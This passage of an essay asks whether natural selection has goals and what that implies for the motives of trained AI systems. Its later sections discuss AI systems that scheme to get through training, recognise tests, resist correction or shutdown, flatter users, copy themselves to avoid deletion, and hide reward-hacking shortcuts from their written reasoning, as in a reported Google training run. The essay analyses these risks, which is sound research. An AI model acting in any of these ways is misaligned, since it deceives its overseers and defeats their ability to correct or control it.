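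Treating selection as a single agent works worst for life as a whole. Selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping, and no sensible goal would explain both. Okasha similarly argues that we can usefully treat an organism as an agent only if its traits have a common purpose, as a cheetah's eyes, legs and claws all contribute to hunting. Most organisms have this unity, though some genes undermine it. The t haplotype, a stretch of mouse DNA, spreads without helping the mouse reproduce. A male with one copy typically passes it to 90 per cent or more of his young instead of half, even though mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile.

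*Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, says that biologists can treat an organism as an agent to help them understand it, without deciding whether it really is one. They sometimes treat genes or groups this way too, but not usually evolution itself. Even this more limited practice has critics. According to *Agential thinking*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who reason this way of "Darwinian Paranoia", and Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith had offered no extended argument for the charge. Gardner's point about solving problems suggests that the practice is worth some risk, provided that biologists test the answers they get from it.

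Selection could also be said to have goals only in the sense that gravity does. A large, cold cloud of hydrogen will reliably collapse into stars, so a person who said that gravity "wants" to make stars would make correct predictions. This comparison seems right about the absence of a mind, but it leaves out why people are tempted to describe selection as an agent. Selection has given birds eyes, wings and behaviours that each help them to reproduce, whereas gravity does not give a cloud hundreds of parts that each help it to collapse. The selection stance captures this difference without adding a mind.

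### The claim that whatever lasts is making inferences

The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed his free-energy principle as a theory of the brain. In 2013 he extended it, arguing that anything with a suitable boundary that keeps its form over time will appear to model its surroundings and act to preserve itself. If he is right, anything that persists in this way has something like beliefs and purposes.

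The argument starts from the fact that a lasting thing spends most of its time in a small share of the states it could be in. A healthy person's temperature, for example, stays close to 37°C. One can therefore assign high probabilities to those states and define the surprise of a state as

surprise = −log₂(probability of the state).

The rarer the state, the greater its surprise, so to go on lasting in the same form is to keep the average surprise low.

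If the inside and outside of a thing affect each other only through the boundary between them, the state of the inside will often be correlated with the state of the outside. A stone warms in the sun, for example, so its temperature carries information about the weather. Friston reads the inside as encoding a guess about the outside. Free energy is never less than the surprise, and equals it when the guess is as good as possible. Statisticians minimise the same quantity to make approximate inferences from data, so a thing that keeps its free energy low behaves as if it were making inferences too.

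Critics reply that this only redescribes persistence. The probabilities are defined by where the thing is usually found, so by definition it usually occupies probable states. A mummy that lies undisturbed in a tomb for 3,000 years also has low surprise, because it stays in the states mummies are usually in. Friston accepts that the principle cannot be falsified and compares it to a principle of mechanics, from which physicists derive testable models by adding details about a particular system. That is a reasonable defence of using the principle to build models of the brain, but the evidence then has to come from the added details. It does not support the idea that a stone is trying to last.

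The principle may not apply to everything that lasts. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues reported in 2022 that its assumptions held for only a very narrow range of some of the simplest systems it could describe. The "guess" in a stone also fails von Bülow's test for beliefs. If a jay wrongly expects no breakfast, its mistake explains why it hid nuts where it did not need them, but calling the stone's temperature a guess adds nothing to what the temperature already explains.

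### What the word adds to a prediction

If "wants" means only that a process tends towards an outcome, the word adds nothing to a prediction. Yudkowsky makes this point about a coin that always lands heads. One can just say that it always lands heads, without saying that it wants to. Someone who says "selection wants things that last" is likewise predicting only that lasting things will accumulate.

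If "wanting" a state means returning to it after a disturbance, knowing what a system wants can let us predict where it will end up without predicting the steps. We can predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will beat an amateur much more easily than we can predict its moves. Similarly, a biologist can expect a population's sex ratio to recover from a shortage of males without knowing which genes will cause the recovery, provided selection has inherited variation to act on. The prediction fails if a disturbance pushes the system out of its basin of attraction.

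If selection has maximised some quantity, a biologist can use that to predict a trait before measuring it. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young. Suppose that a lone chick has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and that each additional chick lowers every chick's chance by ten percentage points because there is less food for each. Five eggs then produce 2.5 survivors on average, four or six produce 2.4, and nine produce only 0.9. A biologist who assumed that selection "wants as many eggs as possible" would therefore predict too many. The calculation also depends on conditions such as those Birch describes. If a bird lays four eggs, those conditions may not have held, or the biologist may have overlooked a cost. For example, raising this year's young may leave the parents less able to breed next year.

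We can predict that something will find new means to the same end only if it represents that end as a goal. If a jay learned that breakfast had moved to the other compartment, we would expect it to change its hiding place that evening, even if no jay had ever faced such a change. Natural selection could alter an inherited habit of hiding food, but only after birds with different habits had gone hungry at different rates. A coming ice age also cannot make selection favour thick fur a thousand years in advance.

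## Predicting what the products of selection will want

The jays hid nuts so that they would have breakfast on a morning when they expected to be hungry. They have this foresight because earlier jays with it left more descendants, but there is no reason to think that a jay has any view about descendants. So a process that selects for one thing can produce an animal that wants something else. Grace thinks that humans are a partial exception, and people who build artificial intelligence would like to know whether their systems will be too.

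### Carrying out adaptations

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky popularised the phrase among people interested in AI in a 2007 essay. An organism has drives, tastes and reflexes that helped its ancestors to reproduce, and it acts on those without working out what would spread its genes today. People like sugar because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit did better when food was scarce, but someone who eats a biscuit now just wants the biscuit. The taste remains even when sweet food becomes so plentiful that it does harm. Douglas's *Optimisation* gives the example of people who eat so much ice cream that they develop heart problems.

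Selection could not easily have done better, because it acts on motives only through what they lead organisms to do. In an invented population without contraception, some people want sex and grow fond of any babies that arrive. Others want as many descendants as possible and know that sex produces them. If both kinds have six children on average, the covariance between motive and fitness is zero, and neither kind becomes more common. Once contraception arrives, the two motives can lead to different behaviour. The first kind may have two children while the second still has six, in which case selection favours the second. In reality, the second kind would probably have done worse before contraception, because planning for descendants takes knowledge that our ancestors lacked and the results take decades to appear.

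The United Nations estimated that nearly a billion women were using contraception in 2021, and that women worldwide were having about 2.25 children each in 2024, down from about five in the 1960s. South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75. A population needs roughly 2.1 to replace itself, so at South Korea's rate each generation would be about 36 per cent of the size of the one before, and a thousand people would have about 130 grandchildren.

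An organism can increase its fitness by having a smaller family, as Lack's birds did when they left more surviving young by laying fewer eggs. But that does not explain small families in rich countries, where well over 99 per cent of children survive to the age of five. Sperm banks are an even clearer test, because donating takes little time and other people raise the children. Few men donate, although a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would be eager to.

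Selection has not stopped, however. If some people have more children because of traits their children inherit, those traits will spread, and people in the distant future may want large families more than we do. The mismatch could therefore be temporary. But someone who predicted in 1900 that people would use their growing wealth to have more children, because selection favours having many, would have been badly wrong about the following century.

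A commenter in an online discussion about which organisms are evolution's "winners" drew two claims from this history. The first is that a learning process that rewards something need not produce a system that wants that thing. Every animal is an example, though most are trivial examples because they have no idea what genetic fitness is. The second is that this remains true even if the system fully understands what the process rewarded and knows that the process created it. The commenter thought humans were the only example of this so far. A biologist can understand inclusive genetic fitness and still decide not to have children.

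Neither claim depends on humans being the most successful species. Even if trees or marine bacteria are more successful than we are by some measure, people still understand fitness and don't pursue it for its own sake. The claims are also quite weak. They imply only that a product need not share the target of the process that made it, and we can't infer from them how often it will.

### Grace's argument about humanity

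Grace accepts that our urges evolved for conditions that have largely disappeared, and she doesn't dispute that we neglect our genes. She thinks we may nevertheless be doing what selection made us for. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. In its broadest sense, natural selection favours whatever tends to exist, so existence is what it selected us for.
2. Humanity, or some important part of what we are, has a decent chance of lasting for a very long time and spreading to other stars and galaxies.
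3. Very few things could do that, so it would be a remarkable success by the standard of existence.
4. Humanity is therefore plausibly serving selection's goal very well, even in conditions very different from those in which our urges evolved.

The first step, that existence is the goal, is the weakest. As gwern objected, selection can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction, and we cannot tell from past selection which of several rival targets was the real one. But the rest of the argument is interesting even if one grants that step.

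The second step is a forecast, and Grace sees a large chance that we will ruin our prospects. Our species has lasted only about 300,000 years. Birth rates also matter here, although the argument was meant to avoid relying on them. If the whole world had South Korea's fertility rate indefinitely, the population would fall from eight billion to less than one person in a little over 20 generations. Nobody expects that, because customs change and selection would favour people who had more children, but a species that reproduces too little will still die out.

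One reader noted that Grace's conclusion could mean either that humanity as a whole is aligned with the goal of existence or that most individual people are. The reader thought the first was probably true but nearly trivial, since humanity is an evolving population of animals and so an instance of natural selection. The reader doubted the second. Many people want to leave behind something that lasts, such as music, children or a grand tomb, but this is one desire among many, and often it is really a desire for status.

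The distinction is a good one, though it does not contradict Grace, who says that we are not trying as hard as we could to last. An economy can grow for a century without any of its members aiming at growth. But the distinction does affect how far we can rely on humanity's survival. If most people wanted above all for humanity to survive, we could expect them to change course when survival required it. But if survival is a by-product of people pursuing comfort, status and curiosity, it may stop when those pursuits no longer support it.

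Another reader was not surprised that people want to survive and spread, because this helps with almost any goal. Someone who wants to write symphonies, cure diseases or collect stamps has to stay alive to do it, and more resources usually help. Trying to survive and spread is therefore poor evidence of what anyone ultimately wants. Suppose a species that shared selection's supposed goal had a 95 per cent chance of trying to colonise space, and an equally capable species with an unrelated goal had a 90 per cent chance. Seeing a species try would multiply the odds that it shared the goal by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

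This also weakens the third step. Spreading through the universe is a narrow target if the alternatives include everything that exists, such as rocks and trees, but it is a much broader target among intelligent planners, because planners with very different goals might all aim at it. The same reader added that there would be much more reason for optimism if the builders of AI needed only a system whose goal was useful for nearly every other goal.

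Most builders need something more specific than a system that lasts. A company that trains a system to translate documents wants accurate translations, and has no use for a system that lasts without producing them. A third reader said that Grace's argument might support the prediction that AI will eventually be very good at surviving, but not that it will do what its makers intended. Its ability to last could even be the problem if the makers want to be able to switch it off.

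A fourth reader imagined a chain of command in which humanity used to report to the selection of genes, which reported to a broader evolution that favours persistence. Humanity has now overthrown its immediate boss and reports directly to that broader evolution. In this picture, people have come to serve persistence better than they serve their genes. But the reader drew a less cheerful lesson for AI, because its developers would be in the position of the overthrown boss.

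### Whether gradient descent is selection

All of these comparisons assume that training an AI system is enough like natural selection to teach us something. At each step, gradient descent moves every adjustable number in a neural network, or parameter, a small distance in the direction that reduces the error, or loss:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss.

Suppose a network has a single parameter s and its loss is (s − 3)², which is lowest at s = 3. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves s from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, then to about 1.46, and the steps shrink as s approaches 3. Most developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope at each step from a random sample of the training examples, so the steps differ somewhat from those the full set would give.

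Arthur argues that this meets his three conditions for cumulative selection. The random samples make the parameters vary. Good sets of values persist because they usually have a shallower slope than poor ones and so change more slowly. Each step is small, so every state resembles the ones just before it. He acknowledges that the variation is not purely random, since the slope pushes it towards improvement, but thinks that including biased searches does little harm. He compares this to selective breeding, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions although people do not call it natural selection. He says that he included the example mostly to stimulate ideas.

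The main objection is still that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, as a doubtful reader of *Optimisation* pointed out. Another reader replied that the candidates are all the small steps the network might take, with the slope determining which one it does take. That describes the procedure correctly, but the other steps never happen, whereas an unfit animal has to live and die before selection removes it. Someone also suggested that training picks out useful circuits already present in the random starting network, as a filter would. Someone else answered that, as far as they knew, this was false.

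The difference may matter in practice. The doubtful reader mentioned research in which a language model trained by an evolutionary method, using many slightly altered copies, ended up behaving differently from one trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent also assigns credit much more precisely. It calculates a separate slope for each parameter, so it can leave a good value almost alone while changing a bad one. The invented lock couldn't do this, because its jolts were as likely to spin correct wheels as wrong ones. Natural selection does it only roughly, because an animal's good and bad genes live or die together.

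Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many AI systems after they have learned from text, looks more like ordinary selection. The system makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. The attempts are rival candidates, although they are pieces of behaviour and not whole networks. As in evolution, a variant has to appear before it can spread, so training cannot reward a trick that the system never tries.

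Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) treats training in much this way. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures how much different pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several models and training set-ups. Price similarly wanted to divide a change into the parts that different causes contributed. Such measurements could be better evidence of what training has in common with evolution than the use of the word "selection" for both.

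The similarity that matters most for predicting motives is that the grader scores what a system does, so two systems that do the same thing for different reasons get the same score. This is true whichever name people prefer for the process.

### Several motives, one reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) build a general account on this point in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They describe an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Motivations are patterns that favour whatever actions the system expects to bring about a certain result. They intend this as a way to predict behaviour, and it doesn't require the system to contain anything like a human desire.

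Their example is a system that learns to write computer programs. Its reward depends on how many automatic tests its programs pass and on the score that a second AI system gives them. They identify three kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible reward:

- **Fitness-seeking:** the system wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to keeping its influence, such as remaining in use.
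- **Scheming:** the system wants something that it can get only after its release, such as a world with more paperclips in the long run, and earns reward in order to be released.
- **A kludge:** the system has a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering the grader, that together earn full marks.

The motive the developers intended may do slightly worse than all three. Suppose that 5 out of 100 tasks have faulty tests that reject a correct program. A system that wants to write correct programs passes 95, while one that wants to pass tests can pass all 100. Training will then favour the second motive, even though the developers wanted the first.

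The three motives that earn full marks lead to the same behaviour during training but to different behaviour in other situations. One such situation is what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | On a faulty test | In an honest test | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants reward | Passes it | Takes the reward | Probably acts as if someone may still be grading it |
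| Wants to stay in use | Passes it | Refuses, to avoid correction | Behaves so that people keep using it |
| Schemes for a long-term goal | Passes it | Probably refuses, to avoid discovery | Tries to gain power |
| Kludge | Passes it | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |
| Does what the developers intended | Fails it | Refuses | Does what the developers intended |

Contraception is a close parallel. Our ancestors' desire for sex would have earned much the same "reward" as a wish for descendants, and people discovered which of the two they had when contraception made it possible to satisfy one without the other.

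How likely a motive is to emerge from training depends on both how much reward it earns and how likely it was before selection began. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. For example, the intended motive might start out 20 times as likely to guide a system as the desire for reward. If training multiplies the relative odds of the desire for reward by four, the intended motive is still five times as likely. If training goes on long enough to multiply those odds by 100, the desire for reward becomes five times as likely as the intended motive. So a small advantage in every task may matter little after short training but a great deal after long training.

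Evolution and AI training have importantly different starting points. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness when selection was shaping their motives, whereas AI systems first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that they therefore acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. It also grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. Similarly, the biologist who chooses to have no children understands fitness without caring about it. But she came to understand it long after selection had formed her drives, so her case does not show what happens when the understanding comes first.

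There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, and almost all of them would give a system a reason to scheme, so simple counting favours scheming. But a schemer has to work out again and again that earning reward serves its distant goal, and training may favour systems that skip this reasoning. A patchwork of habits is faster still, but it may have no habit that suits a new kind of task, and each time this happens, training will strengthen any more general motive that handles the task. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a patchwork may be good enough. None of these arguments is quantitative, so they are better for listing possibilities than for choosing between them.

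Developers also test systems before release and change the training if they dislike the results. This second round of selection often works against the first. A system that only wants reward should do well in training but reveal this in an honest test. Schemers and systems that want to stay in use have a reason to do well in both. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore warn that testing may select for the intended motives or for competent schemers, depending on how well developers can tell them apart. If developers keep adjusting the training until a system passes, they may also teach it to recognise tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

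The account assumes that a motive matters only through the behaviour it produces in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, concedes that a system's own reflection on what it wants might matter more. It also expects culture to become important once AI systems can remember more and communicate better with one another. Human drives, for comparison, have changed little since the 1960s, when women had twice as many children as they do now, so the fall in birth rates must owe a great deal to education, cities, access to contraception and ideas about how to live. Someone who knew only what our ancestors were selected for could not have predicted when that fall would happen or how large it would be.

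### A penalty that systems learned to avoid

In October 2026, Google reported a real example of training that favoured the wrong way of satisfying a grader, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The example involves reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that the developers did not intend. For instance, a program might recognise the test questions and print the expected answers without solving anything. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and in one training run Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

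Shortcut-related language in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that the system did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Features of the answers that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common during it.

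If that last figure is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The system did not mention about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the 126, so the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. That is a much smaller drop than 61 per cent, so the system may also have been using fewer telltale words when it did mention a shortcut. These comparisons are rough because the three figures measure different things.

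Google wanted the system to give up shortcuts, but it penalised only the written reasoning, so the system could also avoid the penalty by no longer writing about them. In Sober's terms, there was selection for reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, and the developers had hoped honest solutions would come with it. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the system kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout, which supports this explanation.

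Training could have made certain words less likely without creating any motive to deceive, just as the virus in Spiegelman's test tubes lost most of its genes without wanting to be shorter. We therefore can't conclude that the system wanted to hide something. But the example shows that selection can make what a system writes about its reasons no longer match what it does. This makes it harder to discover a system's motives by reading its reasoning, even if the system has no motive to conceal them.

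### Competition among AI systems

Companies copy, sell, modify and abandon AI systems, and this process, like training, could select among them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it meets Lewontin's conditions because there are many different systems, developers carry features of older systems over into new ones, and some systems spread more than others. He defines a system's fitness as how much it spreads.

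Useful systems will tend to spread, but Hendrycks thinks some harmful traits will also help systems spread. A system that tells people what they want to hear may be more popular than one that tells them the truth. A system may last longer if its operators are reluctant to shut it down, perhaps because it has persuaded them that an easy off switch would make it less reliable. Gaining power can also help a system spread. Hendrycks expects competition to make these traits more common, because companies and governments that hand more decisions to effective but ruthless systems will beat those that hold back.

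He also writes that, by definition, an AI that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate. This is close to the truism that lasting things accumulate, but it isn't quite true as stated. Pocket calculators do nothing to preserve themselves, but people have made a great many of them and keep making more because they find them useful. Whether self-preservation helps a system spread depends on who copies it and what they like.

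In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Wild animals tend to be selfish because blind selection usually favours looking after oneself, but when people control an animal's reproduction, the results depend on what those people want. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks begins with a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

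They regard AI systems as domesticated in this sense. When they wrote, people decided which systems to develop, release or withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing in the wild with other models. Engineers also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from rival products, so lines of descent are much more tangled than in animals. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might develop AI systems to kill as effectively as possible.

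Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves developers little choice about what to select. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous and regulators punish carelessness. The security failures exposed by the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to expensive lawsuits and helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some early critics expected competition to lower its standards. These cases show that competition can favour safety when customers, courts and regulators reward it. But plane crashes are obvious and passengers have every reason to care about them, whereas a user who enjoys flattery may never notice a fault in the system that provides it.

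AI is also harder to inspect than an aeroplane, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. They point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though sometimes with unwelcome results, such as poisonous potatoes. The comparison is reassuring only for visible traits. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, and a dog that wants to bite has no reason to hide it, because it doesn't know that biting will stop it from being bred. In Google's training run, selection against visible signs of shortcuts left more of the shortcuts hidden.

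Boudry and Friederich consider systems that understand how people are selecting them and hide their true motives. They object that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. They also say that a properly Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and correcting it. These are fair objections to the claim that competition among AI systems creates selfishness, but they do less to show that hidden motives are unlikely. The schemers that Mallen and Shlegeris describe need not value survival for its own sake, because almost any long-term goal would give them a reason to get through training. The argument that survival is useful for nearly every goal doesn't require this either, and Boudry and Friederich mention that argument but deliberately leave it aside.

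Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. Domestic animals that escape and breed without human control become feral, and blind selection takes over again. Similarly, if AI systems began to copy themselves without permission and compete for computers and money, with some variation among the copies, selection would favour those that were best at getting resources and avoiding deletion. Boudry and Friederich think this could be extremely dangerous. The behaviour could arise even if nobody trained it into the systems, because copies that were easy to delete would soon be gone.

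Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to matter less in the long run. People already plan the breeding of their animals, and in rich countries far fewer children die than in the past. Highly intelligent AI systems would presumably also plan their own development rather than leave it to trial and error. But selection can still act on planners if there are several and none controls the others. For example, a company may go out of business even if it foresaw that a less cautious rival would take its customers.
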